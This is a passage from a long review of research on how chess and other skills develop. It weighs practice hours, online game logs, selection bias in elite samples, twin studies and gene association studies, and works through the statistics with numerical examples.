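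Debatin and colleagues report that in the studies Ericsson and Harwell selected, practice explained 29% of the variance, or 61% after correction for measurement error. The choice of studies accounts for only part of the difference between this higher estimate and the 2014 result. If Ericsson and Harwell corrected only for unreliability, getting from 29% to 61% requires the reliabilities of the two measures to multiply to about 0.48, or about 0.69 each if the two are equal. With reliabilities of 0.8, the corrected figure would be 45%. Whether practice explains more or less than half of the variance therefore depends partly on how unreliable one assumes the answers to be.

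Debatin and colleagues tried to measure the quality of practice directly. They recruited 178 German-speaking tournament players through the chess site ChessBase and asked how many hours a week they spent on serious practice aimed at improvement, now and a year earlier. The players also rated, from 1 to 5, how far they received high-quality training tailored to them. Practice predicted improvement in chess ratings over the year more than three times as strongly for players whose training quality was one standard deviation above average as for players with average training quality.

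Among players with average training, an extra six hours of practice a week (one standard deviation) went with about 8 more rating points over the year, compared with about 26 among players with better training. But the same equation implies that players one standard deviation below average in training quality would lose about 10 points by practising six hours more. Practice is unlikely to make people worse, so the equation probably exaggerates the effect of quality. Training quality was also measured with a single question, which is crude, and players who had just improved may have rated their training more highly.

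Burgoyne and colleagues had found no such interaction among their 377 players. Study hours were no more effective for those who had taken more private or group lessons. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because years of lessons are not the same as tailored training, and a peak rating reflects a whole career rather than one year. Good practice probably counts for more than poor practice, as nearly everyone in this dispute accepts, but how much more is uncertain. A better measure of practice quality could raise the share of differences in skill that practice explains. But if talented players are better at finding their own weaknesses or attracting good coaches, some of that share would reflect talent.

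### What recalled hours cannot show

Even perfect memories would leave the direction of cause unclear, since good players may practise more because they are good.

Suppose that every 100 hours of practice beyond the first 1,000 adds 5 rating points for everyone. After 1,000 hours, one player has reached 1700 and another 1500. The first wins often and practises for another 4,000 hours, ending at 1900. The second loses interest after another 1,000 hours and ends at 1550. A survey would show a difference of 350 points and 3,000 hours, or about 12 points per 100 hours, more than twice the real effect of practice. The early gap of 200 points, whatever its cause, makes the later hours look more useful than they were. If slow learners instead keep practising until they catch up, a survey will understate the benefit.

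Surveys of tournament players are also distorted by people quitting, since most of those who try chess and make little progress give it up and never appear in the surveys. Burgoyne and colleagues discuss a study of Dutch players in a national training programme, which found that practice helped those who later dropped out as much as those who stayed. That is some evidence against the distortion. But everyone in the programme was already among the best for their age, so the study couldn't include children who had given up after a few discouraging months.

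A player's skill can also bias their estimate of past practice. Strong players who can't recall their early hours may reason that they must have practised a lot, while weak players may assume they did little. Some strong players who like to think of themselves as talented may instead underestimate their practice. Burgoyne and colleagues say it is unclear whether these errors raise or lower the correlation overall.

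## Records of players' careers and game logs

Chess websites store the time and result of nearly everything their members do, so researchers can measure practice without the recall errors of the surveys. Chess federations keep decades of ratings, which show how fast players improved and when they peaked. But both sources cover only people who kept playing or became strong enough to enter the lists.

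### Practice on chess sites

*Not All Practice Is Created Equal* (*Psychological Science*, 2026) analysed the logged activity and ratings of 44,213 people on Chess.com. The players spent more than 90% of their time on games and very little on activities that resemble deliberate practice. An hour of those activities was associated with 3.61 times as much improvement as an hour of games, though the association varied among these activities.

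Suppose a player spends 90 hours on the site playing games and 10 practicing, and that an hour of games adds 0.1 rating points and an hour of practice adds 3.61 times as much. The games add 9 points and the practice 3.6, so practice takes a tenth of the time and produces 29% of the progress. Splitting the 100 hours equally would add about 23 points instead of 12.6. This assumes that practice caused the improvement and that the fiftieth hour of practice helps as much as the first, and logs can't establish either. A player who takes up practice in a burst of enthusiasm may also concentrate harder during games, in which case 3.61 is too high.

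The result supports Ericsson's complaint that adding up all of a player's hours treats unequal activities as equal. It seems to conflict with the Buenos Aires survey, in which time spent with other players explained more of the variance in ratings than solitary study did. But that time included slow tournament games, which require hours of concentration, while most online games last only minutes. Under Ericsson's strict definition, most of what people do alone on a website would not count as deliberate practice, because no teacher sets it.

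The figure also doesn't measure how much of the difference between players comes from practice. In the 2014 pooled analysis, practice explained the least of that difference in the studies that kept logs, and the Chess.com result doesn't contradict this. If everyone improved 3.61 times faster through practice than through games, but some people improved twice as fast as others at both, the ratio would be the same for all players, and people with identical logs would still differ greatly in skill.

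Players learn more from some games than from others. Schut, Russek and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in online chess increases with more time spent thinking*, followed 1,873 players on Lichess, each of whom had played hundreds or thousands of games over months or years. Players improved more if they spent longer planning their moves and if they met a wider range of opening positions. Both ideas came from artificial intelligence, where programs learn from positions they imagine while planning as well as from those they reach, and benefit from varied training examples. But the players chose their own habits, and those who play slowly and try new openings may be more serious about improving in ways that the site doesn't record.

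Meireles and colleagues took Lichess-style records of about a million online games that some 820 people played between 2013 and 2015, labelled each person as a fast learner or not, and trained a program to distinguish the two groups from their behaviour alone. Such a program can find habits that go with fast learning, but it can't show whether slow learners would learn faster if they adopted those habits.

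Chess logs rarely include players' first games, since many people join a site after years of playing elsewhere. In 2014, Tom Stafford and Michael Dewar studied 854,064 players of a simple online game that required quick perception, decisions and hand movements. The game was new to its players, so the log included their first attempts. People who practiced more had higher scores, as did those who spread their practice over time. Players whose early scores varied more also did better later, perhaps because they were trying different approaches before settling on one. Playing was voluntary, so the later scores come only from people who kept playing.

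### Go professionals after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. Within a few years professionals could study with programs stronger than any human. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using a superhuman program to estimate how much better or worse each move was than the alternatives. The quality of the professionals' moves improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried previously unseen moves more often, and these moves became associated with better decisions.

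Genes can't explain such a quick improvement, especially as many of the same professionals were playing before and after it. The best players of 2015 therefore had not reached any inherited limit. They are stronger evidence of this than the typesetters who sped up for a bonus, because they were already training full time, with professional teachers and centuries of recorded theory. They lacked knowledge of better moves. Some of the improvement may come from memorising the openings the programs play most, rather than from better judgement in general.

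Like the rise in average height, though, the change doesn't explain why one professional beats another. If every player's moves improved by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same.

Some chess players say that programs have changed them too. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, quote Carlsen in June 2019 describing AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, as a hero whose influence had made his playing style very different. By then he had been world champion for more than five years.

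### What a list of strong players leaves out

Ratings allow researchers to follow careers over decades, but the results depend on whose ratings they use. *Restricting range restricts conclusions* (Vaci, Gula and Bilalić, 2014) compared the FIDE database with that of the German chess federation. As of 2008, each contained about 120,000 players. FIDE at first listed only players rated above 2200, then lowered the threshold to 2000 in the 1990s and later to about 1500. The German federation recorded all its members, including beginners.

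The two databases show very different patterns of improvement. In the FIDE data, players appear at around age 10 with an average rating of 1900, then climb slowly to a peak at 39. In the German data, players start as novices, improve quickly at first, and also peak at 39. The FIDE list excludes players who are not yet strong, so its data alone could make it look as if chess players are nearly fully formed at ten and improve little over the next three decades. Vaci and colleagues say this restriction also distorts estimates of how fast skill declines with age.

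This is an example of selection bias, the distortion from studying only people who have passed some filter. It is directly relevant to Howard (2009), a study of talent that used the international records to compare how many years and games players needed to become grandmasters. Players who progressed faster tended to reach a higher peak after extensive play, and a factor analysis, which looks for a hidden variable behind several correlated measures, pointed to a natural talent that limits how far a player can go.

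But the records miss the start of each player's development. Suppose two players enter the international list at 14 with a rating of 2200 and both become grandmasters four years later. One learned the rules at 11, the other at 5. In the records they look equally fast, although one took seven years to become a grandmaster and the other 13. The player who seems fastest may have had the most training before entering the list. Vaci and colleagues argue that data without the early years or the people who gave up can't establish that talent differs between players, though they don't deny that it could.

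The same problem affects comparisons between men and women. Studies of the FIDE data regularly find sex differences in how players acquire skill. Studies of the German and American databases also found differences in average and top ratings, but they showed that these might arise because men and women take up and quit competitive chess at different rates. Researchers can't test that explanation with the FIDE data, because people who quit before becoming strong aren't in it. Complete records are also more useful for studying several causes together. Hess reports in *Chess Player Study Shows Intelligence Alone Isn't Enough to Become a Master* that Vaci and others did this with the intelligence and practice of 90 players.

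### Child stars and adult champions

Career records seem able to show whether child prodigies become adult champions. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) tried to answer this question in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, using 19 datasets covering 34,839 top adult performers, including Olympic medallists, Nobel laureates, opera composers and chess players. Two of the co-authors, Hambrick and Macnamara, had also led the pooled analyses of practice hours.

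For chess, they took the 77 players who ranked in the world under-14 top ten between 2001 and 2006 and followed them to age 32. They also traced the earlier rankings of all 26 players who held an adult top-ten place between April 2015 and March 2024. They concluded that the young and adult top tens were nearly 90% different people. The same held for the top three at each age, and for junior and senior international athletes.

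The athletes show how the researchers calculated this percentage. Of the international juniors, 82% never reached that level as seniors, and 72% of the international seniors had not reached it as juniors. So if there were 100 junior internationals, 18 would succeed as seniors. Those 18 would make up 28% of the senior internationals, of whom there would therefore be about 64. Counting the 18 only once, 146 people would have been internationals at one age or the other, and 18 of 146 is 12%. The remaining 88% would have succeeded at only one age. (The researchers' own figure is 87%, because they worked from unrounded numbers.)

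Early success still predicts senior success. Fewer than 1% of young athletes reach an international junior championship, yet they supply 28% of senior internationals. Güllich and colleagues report that junior internationals are 49 times likelier than other young athletes to reach a senior international championship. That figure comes from seven samples totalling 1.8 million athletes, none of them chess players. It is a ratio of odds, and odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 18% of junior internationals succeed, their odds are 0.18/0.82, or 0.22. Odds 49 times lower correspond to a success rate of about 0.44%, so junior internationals would be about 40 times as likely to succeed.

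There are also few places in the adult top ten. Even if all 26 adults who reached it had come from the 77 children, two-thirds of the children would not have reached it.

Among the best adults, the very best had been slightly worse as children than those just below them. The 15 players who had ranked in the world's top three were, at their peak, 48 rating points above the nine whose best rank was fourth to tenth. At age 14, the top-three players had been 62 points below the other group, and fewer of them had become grandmasters by that age. The same pattern appeared when 508 world-class athletes were compared with 420 who were only among the best in their countries, and when 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry were compared with 1,595 nominees who never won.

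Practice followed the same pattern in sport. Among juniors, the better athletes had practised their main sport more and other sports less. But adult world-class athletes had started their main sport later than national-class athletes and practised it less. They had also practised other sports more, with an average of two other sports over nine years of childhood and adolescence. Güllich and colleagues suggest that trying several fields helps people find the one that suits them, makes them better learners, or protects them from burnout and injury. They recommend that youth programmes stop choosing only the best young performers and encourage more variety. Güllich and colleagues have no data on whether top chess players practised other activities, so their advice is based on an analogy with sport, science and music when applied to chess.

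Even if the finding about early performance is correct, it does not show how much of success comes from talent, because a 14-year-old's rating reflects years of training as well as ability. A child coached since the age of six and a child who has barely studied could have the same rating, the first mostly through training and the second mostly through ability.

### The selection-bias objection

Critics soon objected that the second finding may result from which people were studied. The statistical geneticist Michel Nivard wrote that early and adult performance go together in the whole population, but that looking only at the elite reverses the relationship. He calls the negative slope "the mechanical consequence of selection" in a passage quoted in *Selektions bias*, a post on the Danish blog Punditokraterne. The computer scientist Alex Dimakis made a similar argument in a post that the statistician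 Andrew Gelman shared on his blog. Dimakis added that the lack of overlap between young and adult stars is unsurprising because so many more children are not stars.

The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* found, in simulations and in real careers from chess and athletics, that factors that help early in development can seem to lose their effect, or even become harmful, when researchers look only at world-class adults. The size of the distortion depended on who remained in the sample and how narrowly the researchers defined the elite.

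A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose a player's adult skill is the sum of early skill and later gain. Both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and they are independent, so a child's skill doesn't predict how much the child will improve. Adult skill then has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The correlation between early and adult skill is 1/1.41, or about 0.71.

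In this model, a strong link between early and adult skill is enough to produce the first finding, with numbers much like those for real athletes. Of the children in the top 1%, 27% are also in the top 1% as adults. By the method Güllich and colleagues used, the two groups are 84% different people, and a stricter cutoff would raise that figure. Yet the odds of reaching the adult top 1% are about 51 times as high for a child in the top 1% as for other children.

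Now suppose that researchers study only the adults in the top 1%. Most of these people are close to the cutoff, since few are far above it, so the variance of their adult skill falls from 2 to 0.194. Early skill can be written as

early skill = ½ × adult skill + ½ × (early skill − later gain)

The second term is independent of adult skill, and its variance remains 0.5 whatever the cutoff. The variance of early skill among the elite is therefore 0.194/4 + 0.5 = 0.548, and its covariance with adult skill, a measure of how far the two move together, is 0.194/2 = 0.097. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the new correlation:

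0.097 / √(0.548 × 0.194) ≈ 0.30

The correlation between early and adult skill has fallen from 0.71 to 0.30, although early skill matters exactly as much for each player as before. This is range restriction, in which a correlation weakens because the people studied are too similar. *Right-Tail Range Restriction* describes a similar argument about intelligence: some researchers concluded from weak correlations among experts that ability plays no part in expertise, and critics replied that studying only experts leaves out much of the variation in ability.

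The correlation between early skill and later gain changes more, from 0 in the whole population to about −0.82 in the elite. For example, one elite adult might reach a total skill of 3.5 with 2.5 from childhood and 1 from later gain, and another with 1 from childhood and 2.5 from later gain. People with little of both don't reach the elite. In the model, outstanding children don't stop improving and late developers have no special capacity for growth, though data on the elite alone would suggest both. By the same reasoning, if talent and practice both raise skill, the hardest-working champions will tend to look less talented than other champions, even if talent and practice are unrelated in everyone else.

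### Whether the objection explains the results

However, selecting people by their adult skill did not reverse the link between early and adult skill in this model. At any level of adult skill, the average early skill is half as high. Removing everyone below a cutoff doesn't change that average at any level above the cutoff, so the best adults still tend to have been more skilled as children than the second-best. If the elite chess players followed the model, the top three should have been about 24 points ahead of the others at 14, half their 48-point lead at their peak.

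A different filter does reverse the correlation between early and adult skill. If the sample includes everyone who was in the top 1% either as a child or as an adult, the correlation falls from 0.71 to about −0.31. A person who was unremarkable as a child is in this sample only if they became an exceptional adult, while a child star can be in it as a mediocre adult. Statisticians call being in such a sample a collider, because both early and adult skill affect it. Requiring people to be outstanding at both ages would not reverse the correlation, since child stars who faded would drop out along with the late developers.

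For the chess comparison, Güllich and colleagues grouped players by adult ranking and then looked up their ratings at 14. A commenter on the newsletter The Common Reader accused them of using the either-or filter and said they should have started with elite adults and looked back at their childhoods. The researchers did this for chess, so the simplest version of the objection does not explain the 62-point gap.

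Chance may explain it instead. If ratings at 14 had a standard deviation of 150 points among such players, the difference between the averages of groups of 15 and nine would typically be off by about 63 points. If the top three truly led by 24 points, an error large enough to put them 62 points behind, or an equally large error in the other direction, would then occur about one time in five. The top three also included older players who grew up without strong chess computers and might look slow at 14 beside players born later. Güllich and colleagues list one of them, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand, as an example of someone who seemed less remarkable when young. Another commenter on The Common Reader pointed out that Anand played for India's senior team at 15, won the national championship at 16 and became a grandmaster at 18.

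Chance is a poor explanation for the differences among athletes, because that sample is much larger. The differences are moderate, around half a standard deviation for practice in other sports. Athletes may have stayed in the national-class group through either early success or fast improvement, a filter the researchers did not apply themselves. Sports federations support athletes who did well as juniors, which may keep some competing at national level who would otherwise have quit. Late starters have no such record and stay only if they are improving fast. The national-class group would then contain many athletes who succeeded early, and the comparison would make early success look harmful.

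People may also reach the top by more than one route. Suppose that one person in a thousand in the model gets an extra gain of 6 in adulthood, regardless of early skill, perhaps because they find the ideal coach or mature late. Nearly all adults with a skill above 6 will have had this boost, and their early skill will average only about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean. Adults between 4.4 and 6 are mostly players without it, who had to be excellent both early and late, and their early skill averages about 1.6. The very best adults would have been worse as children than the runners-up, even though early skill benefits every player equally and the researchers selected people only by adult skill.

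Güllich and colleagues had anticipated statistical objections, arguing that neither range restriction nor regression to the mean (the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones) could produce a negative link between early and peak performance, or opposite effects of practice among juniors and seniors. They are right about those two mechanisms, which weaken a link without reversing it. But they didn't address either-or filters or multiple routes, which can reverse it.

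The reversal therefore accurately describes elite athletes, but it is weak evidence that early success or early practice holds anyone back. Rutgers' *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?* (2026), a guide for parents and coaches, warns that a negative correlation within an elite-only sample can't support the slogan that early success hurts children. It still recommends playing several sports, partly because intense early training carries a risk of burnout.

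To test whether early specialisation causes athletes or chess players to plateau, researchers would need to follow a large group of children from their first lessons, including those who later quit, and compare children who were equally good at the start but trained differently. The German chess database comes closer to this than the FIDE list because it includes beginners and people who dropped out, but it records ratings and games, not what players did between games.

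## Twin and family studies

Career records can't separate talent from training, because a strong 14-year-old may owe a high rating to either. Researchers can also try to separate them by comparing relatives. Galton saw that eminence runs in families, but parents pass on books, money and coaching as well as genes, so the resemblance could come from any of these. A lack of resemblance is just as hard to interpret. Hambrick and Tucker-Drob (2014) note in *The genetics of music accomplishment* that Ericsson and colleagues' 1993 paper cited a study that found no meaningful resemblance in physical ability between Olympic athletes and their parents. But most of the parents had presumably never trained like Olympians, so a talent that ran in the family might not have shown in them.

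### How twins separate genes from upbringing

Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins, like other siblings, share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in one home at the same time, so if identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, researchers attribute the extra resemblance to genes.

Twin researchers divide the variance of a trait into three shares that add up to 1. A, the heritability, is the share associated with genetic differences. C is the share associated with the shared environment, meaning everything besides genes that makes twins in one family alike, such as their parents' income or a good chess club at their school. E is the share associated with the nonshared environment, meaning everything besides genes that makes twins differ, such as separate friends or illnesses. E also includes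 measurement error.

The correlation between twins equals the share of variance that comes from what they have in common. Identical twins have all of A and C in common, and fraternal twins have half of A and all of C:

r(identical) = A + C

r(fraternal) = ½A + C

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves ½A, which gives the formulas

heritability = 2 × (r(identical) − r(fraternal))

shared environment = 2 × r(fraternal) − r(identical)

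nonshared environment = 1 − r(identical)

If scores in a game correlated at 0.60 between identical twins and 0.35 between fraternal twins, heritability would be 2 × (0.60 − 0.35) = 50%. The shared environment would account for 2 × 0.35 − 0.60 = 10% of the variance, and the nonshared environment for the remaining 40%. *The genetics of specific cognitive abilities* reports average correlations of 0.71 and 0.43 across 11 kinds of mental ability, which gives 56% for genes, 15% for the shared environment and 29% for the nonshared environment.

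The formula doubles the difference between two correlations, so it also doubles the error in that difference. With 300 pairs of each kind, the 50% estimate in the example would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points either way. Small twin studies therefore give very imprecise estimates, and even large ones leave a fairly wide range.

### When the assumptions fail

The method assumes that identical twins do not live in more similar environments than fraternal twins in ways that matter for the trait. Parents might violate this assumption by, for example, sending identical twins to the same chess coach more often than fraternal twins because they think of them as a unit. If such treatment added 0.05 to the identical twins' correlation in the example, the correlation without it would be 0.55, and heritability would be 40% instead of 50%. Violations like this make the method overestimate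 the effect of genes and underestimate the effect of the shared environment.

It also assumes that people choose partners at random with respect to the trait. If keen chess players tend to marry each other, their children receive similar chess-related genes from both parents, and fraternal twins share more than half of them. Suppose they share 60%, the true heritability is 50%, and shared environment explains 10% of the variation. The fraternal correlation is then 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.40, and the formula estimates heritability at 40%. This error is in the opposite direction from the first, and nobody knows how large either is for chess.

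A third assumption is that the effects of genes simply add up. Some advantages may depend on particular combinations of genes, which identical twins always share and fraternal twins rarely do. Correlations of 0.60 for identical twins and 0.20 for fraternal twins would give a heritability of 80% and a shared environment of −20%, which is impossible. Researchers who see this pattern add a separate term for combined effects to their model. Twins who volunteer for studies may also differ from everyone else, as *Can We Validate the Results of Twin Studies?* (2017) points out.

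### Self-rated talent for chess and other skills

The twin study closest to talent in games is Vinkhuyzen, van der Sluis and colleagues (2009), *The heritability of aptitude and exceptional talent across different domains*. They asked 1,685 pairs of Dutch twins aged 12 to 24 how good they were in nine fields, including chess, sports, mathematics, music and memory. Across fields, heritability ranged from 32% to 71% for aptitude, meaning skill within the normal range, and from 50% to 92% for exceptional talent. The shared environment had little influence on either.

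These twins rated their own chess skill, and nobody tested it. A self-rating reflects confidence as well as skill, and confidence may itself be partly heritable. *Phenotypic, genetic, and environmental relationships between self-reported talents and measured intelligence* reports that self-assessed intelligence was 51% heritable in a study of 3,785 pairs of young twins. The genetic correlation between self-assessed and measured intelligence, which shows how far the same genetic differences affect both, was 0.53. Squaring that number gives 0.28, so nearly three-quarters of the genetic variance in self-assessed intelligence was unrelated to the genetic variance in test scores.

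Twins may also rate themselves against each other. A fraternal twin who regularly loses to a stronger brother may call himself a poor player even though he would beat most of his class. Such comparisons lower the fraternal correlation, which raises the estimate of heritability and lowers that of the shared environment. Few people call themselves exceptional, so talent estimates must also rest on a small number of pairs, which weakens them.

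*The genetic basis of music ability* contrasts the Dutch results with those of Hilary Coon and Gregory Carey, who used American twins' reports of their musical activities and prizes. In these data, the shared environment nearly always outweighed genes. Performing outside school was an exception among males, with heritability at 38% and the shared environment at 18%, but among females the figures were 10% and 63%. Parents pay for the lessons and instruments that performing depends on, so it makes sense that the family environment matters more for achievements than for teenagers' opinions of their own talent.

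*KIBRA Gene Variant Is Associated with Ability in Chess and Science* (Ahmetov, Valeeva and colleagues, 2023) gives the heritability of chess skill as 48%. The figure appears to come from the Dutch self-ratings, which measure how good young people think they are at chess.

### Genes that work through practice

Some people might inherit a greater willingness to practise. The Psychonomic Society's *Unlocking your inner Mozart* gives the example of someone whose genes incline them to study chess instead of going to a party. Geneticists call this a gene–environment correlation, because people with different genes end up with different experiences. The twin formulas count the resulting differences as genetic.

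A skill can be heritable even if talent limits no one. If chess skill depended only on hours of practice and rose by the same amount with each hour, and half of the variance in hours were genetic, skill would be 50% heritable. Anyone who practiced as much as a grandmaster would still play as well as one.

How much people play is partly heritable. Nilsson, Kuja-Halkola and colleagues (2023), in *The genetics of gaming*, asked the parents of 32,006 Swedish twins how often their children played video games at ages 9, 15 and 18. Among boys, genes explained 31% of the variance at 9, 63% at 15 and 54% at 18. Among girls, genes explained 19% to 23%, and the shared environment explained 60% to 70%.

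Hambrick and Tucker-Drob estimated how much of the genetic effect on musical achievement passes through practice. They reanalysed Coon and Carey's sample of 850 same-sex twin pairs, who had taken an American scholarship test in 1962, at about 17. The twins had reported whether they practised an instrument frequently, occasionally or not at all. Hambrick and Tucker-Drob counted twins as accomplished if they reported at least one of seven achievements, from a good rating in a school music contest to playing with a professional orchestra. Accomplishment correlated at 0.88 between identical twins and 0.75 between fraternal twins, so heritability was 26% and the shared environment accounted for about 61%. Practice was 38% heritable.

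In their model, the strength of the link from genes to practice was 0.613 and that of the link from practice to accomplishment was 0.404, which multiply to 0.248 for the route through practice. All other genetic routes together had a strength of 0.450. Squaring 0.248 and 0.450 gives the shares of variance, about 6% and 20%, which add up to the 26%. Practice therefore carried about a quarter of the genetic influence. The true share may be larger, because a three-step answer about practice misses most of the detail in a person's training history, and any effect of that detail is counted under the other routes.

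Accomplishment was also 43% heritable among twins who practised at least occasionally, compared with 1% among those who did not practise. That fits the idea that talent for music stays hidden in people who never take up an instrument. The practice measure is odd, however, since 50 of the 269 accomplished twins said they did not practise at all. Some may have been singers, whom a question about instruments would miss, and others may have given up.

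Ericsson and Harwell objected that a good rating in a school contest is far below the level of the Berlin violinists. When they reanalysed the data with a standard matching the Berlin students, the genetic effect was no longer statistically significant. But of the roughly 1,700 twins, only 19 reported a good rating in a national contest and only 27 had played with a professional orchestra. With so few cases, the analysis could easily miss a moderate genetic effect.

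### Identical twins who practised different amounts

If practice improves a skill, an identical twin who practises more should be better at it than the twin who practises less. The two have the same genes and grew up in the same family, so neither can explain a difference between them. Mosing, Madison and colleagues (2014) compared 10,500 Swedish twins in this way in *Practice Does Not Make Perfect*.

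In the whole sample, people who had practised music more did better on tests of rhythm, melody and pitch, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.36. But within pairs of identical twins, the one who had practised more scored no better than the other. The amount of practice was 40% to 70% heritable. Mosing and her colleagues concluded that practice may not cause musical ability at all, and that genes influence both the ability and the inclination to practise.

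Errors in recalled practice hours weaken comparisons within twin pairs more than comparisons between strangers. If reported hours have a reliability of 0.8 and the twins' hours correlate at 0.6, the reliability of the difference between twins is only (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5. That would shrink the correlation between practice and ability within pairs by about 30%, but would not remove it.

A more serious objection is that the tests measured listening and did not require the twins to play anything. The twins judged which of two tones was higher, picked out the changed note in a repeated melody, and said whether two rhythms were the same. Ericsson and Harwell quote a caveat in the 2014 study that measuring success in the musical world might have given different results, though they mistakenly give the 40% to 70% heritability of practice as that of ability. They add that they repeatedly asked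 for an analysis of the professional musicians in the sample and that no such analysis had appeared five years later.

According to *Testing the Deliberate Practice Theory* (Mosing, Verweij and colleagues, 2024), scores on the tests explain 19% of the variance in real-life musical achievement. But pianists don't specifically practise telling tones apart. Just as the student who memorised digits hardly improved with letters, someone might play far better after years at the piano while their hearing stayed about the same. The twin result is strong evidence that practice does little for this general listening ability, but weak evidence about skill at an instrument or a game.

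Studies of identical twins who lived very differently show that training can change the body and brain. Ericsson and Harwell describe a pair in which one twin became a track coach and marathon runner and the other a truck driver who took little exercise. After 30 years, the runner's maximum oxygen uptake was more than 20% higher than his brother's. In another study, researchers scanned the brains of nine pairs in which only one twin still played a keyboard instrument, and that twin had practised at least 1,000 hours more than the other. They found differences in both grey and white matter. These are differences in fitness and brain structure, however, not in how well anyone plays an instrument or a game, and nine pairs is a small sample.

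### Whether genes matter less after long practice

Deliberate practice theory predicts that heritability falls as people practise. Mosing, Verweij and colleagues tested this in 6,471 members of the same Swedish group, including 1,302 complete pairs, using the listening tests and the twins' estimates of lifetime practice hours. Across the whole sample, genes explained 50% of the variance in test scores, the shared environment 22% and everything else 28%.

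The variance was smaller among people who had practised more. The genetic part stayed about the same while the shared and nonshared environmental parts shrank, so heritability, the genetic share of the variance, rose. For example, if the genetic part stayed at 50 units while the shared part fell from 22 to 17 and the nonshared part from 28 to 18, heritability would rise from 50% to 59% (50/85). Mosing and colleagues found the same pattern when they left out people who had never played or sung.

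The result is evidence against a fall in heritability, but weaker evidence of a rise. Only the decline in the nonshared part was statistically significant. That part includes measurement error, and experienced musicians may guess less often on a listening test, which would raise heritability without a change in the role of talent. People with little aptitude may also have quit early, leaving a more uniform group with many hours of practice. Many of the twins had practised little or not at all, so the study provides little evidence about people with 10,000 hours.

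It also gives no sign that gifted people gain more from each hour of practice. If some people did so for genetic reasons, the genetic variance should grow with practice, but it stayed flat here. Better evidence for such a difference comes from a 2024 study by Wesseldijk and colleagues, cited by Mosing and colleagues. The study used polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many DNA variants to predict a trait. The link between practice and musical expertise was stronger in people whose scores predicted higher cognitive performance.

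Ericsson and Harwell argue that studies of ordinary twins cannot settle the matter for experts, because experts have trained in ways that few twins in a national register ever will. Plomin and colleagues tried to get closer to expertise by studying unusually good readers. In *Nature, nurture, and expertise* (2014), they attribute more than half of the gap between expert and normal readers to genes, and less than a fifth to the shared environment. But nearly all children spend years learning to read at school, so their amount of practice varies much less than that of chess players, which raises heritability.

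Twins who are elite performers might provide a direct test, but Ericsson reviewed the records and found very few, fewer than chance would predict. Estimating the heritability of becoming a grandmaster would require many pairs in which at least one twin is a grandmaster.

### Measured skill at games

There appears to be no twin study of chess ratings and no genome-wide search for variants associated with them. All the heritability figures for chess come from self-ratings. The evidence for esports (competitive video gaming) is equally thin. For *Driven by Dopamine*, a review of genes that affect the brain's dopamine system, Majchrzak, Humińska-Lisowska and Leońska-Duniec (2026) searched three databases. They call their conclusions about esports speculative because so few studies have examined players.

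The nearest substitute is a set of game-like tests. In *Evidence for a unitary structure of spatial cognition beyond general intelligence* (2020), Malanchini, Rimfeld and colleagues had twins complete six tasks in a virtual environment, such as finding their way by landmarks, memorising a route and reading a map. Scores were consistent when the twins repeated the tasks (average correlation 0.74) and moderately heritable. But the tasks were new to the twins, and a talent for handling a new virtual world may matter much less after a thousand hours in the same game.

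### Single genes and genome-wide studies

Twin studies estimate how much genes matter in total without identifying any of them. Researchers have searched for particular genes longest in sport. The best known is ACTN3, which codes for a protein in fast muscle fibres. People who inherit two copies of a variant that produces no working protein are rarer among elite sprinters than in the general population.

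Genome-wide association studies, which compare variants across the whole genome in thousands of people, have not supported an early review's suggestion that a single gene might explain 20% to 40% of the differences between people in traits such as strength or endurance. Ericsson and Harwell cite a review that found no single gene accounting for even a few percent of the variance in any athletic trait, and this is true of ACTN3 too. No gene has consistently distinguished world-class endurance runners from sedentary adults.

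Ericsson and Harwell take these results as a reason to doubt that genes matter much, apart from those for height and body size. But a trait can be highly heritable without any single important gene if thousands of variants each have a tiny effect. Researchers have linked at least 3,952 variants to how long people stay in education. For most traits, though, the variants measured in such studies explain less variance than twin studies attribute to genes. Twin studies may overestimate heritability somewhat, and the DNA studies may miss rare variants.

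Genetic studies of mental skill in sport have mostly tested a few genes chosen in advance. Akkuş, Eyipınar and Buzdagli (2026), in *Association of Cognition-Related Genetic Polymorphisms with Elite Athlete Status*, pooled 17 studies of five variants associated with thinking, motivation or mood. Two were more common in elite athletes than in other people. One, which affects how quickly the brain breaks down dopamine, had an odds ratio of 1.11. If half of the gene copies in the general population were of this kind, about 53% of the athletes' copies would be, a difference too small to help identify future champions. This result is also not statistically significant after a standard correction for testing five variants (p = 0.013, against a threshold of 0.01). The other variant, with an odds ratio of 1.40, remains significant.

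Ahmetov and colleagues did the same for chess with one variant of KIBRA, a gene associated with memory. They compared 194 Kazakh, Russian and Tatar players with 2,166 other people. The odds of carrying the favourable version were about twice as high among the players. All nine grandmasters carried it, compared with 54% of the Russian comparison group. If the variant had no connection with chess, the probability of all nine carrying it would be about 1 in 270.

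The result is interesting but fragile. The study compared players with non-players without examining ratings, and 135 of the 194 players were far below elite level. Only the Russian result remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Ancestry could also produce a false association, because the favourable version made up 32% of gene copies in the Russian comparison group, 42% in the Tatar one and 55% in the Kazakh one. If the Russian players had somewhat more mixed ancestry than their comparison group, the version would be more common among them even if it had no effect on chess.

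A genome-wide study of ratings would need far more players. It tests about a million variants, so the evidence for each one must be very strong. By the usual standards, reliably detecting a variant that explains 0.1% of the variance in ratings takes about 40,000 people, a third of the players on either the FIDE or the German list in 2008.

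## Tests of intelligence, perception and reaction speed in players

Even a reliable heritability figure for chess skill would not show which abilities the genes influence. Psychologists look for those abilities by testing players' intelligence, eyesight or reaction speed and checking whether better players score higher. Nearly all of these studies test people who have played for years, so better players may score higher because the ability improves their play, because playing has improved the ability, or because people with the ability are more likely to take up the game.

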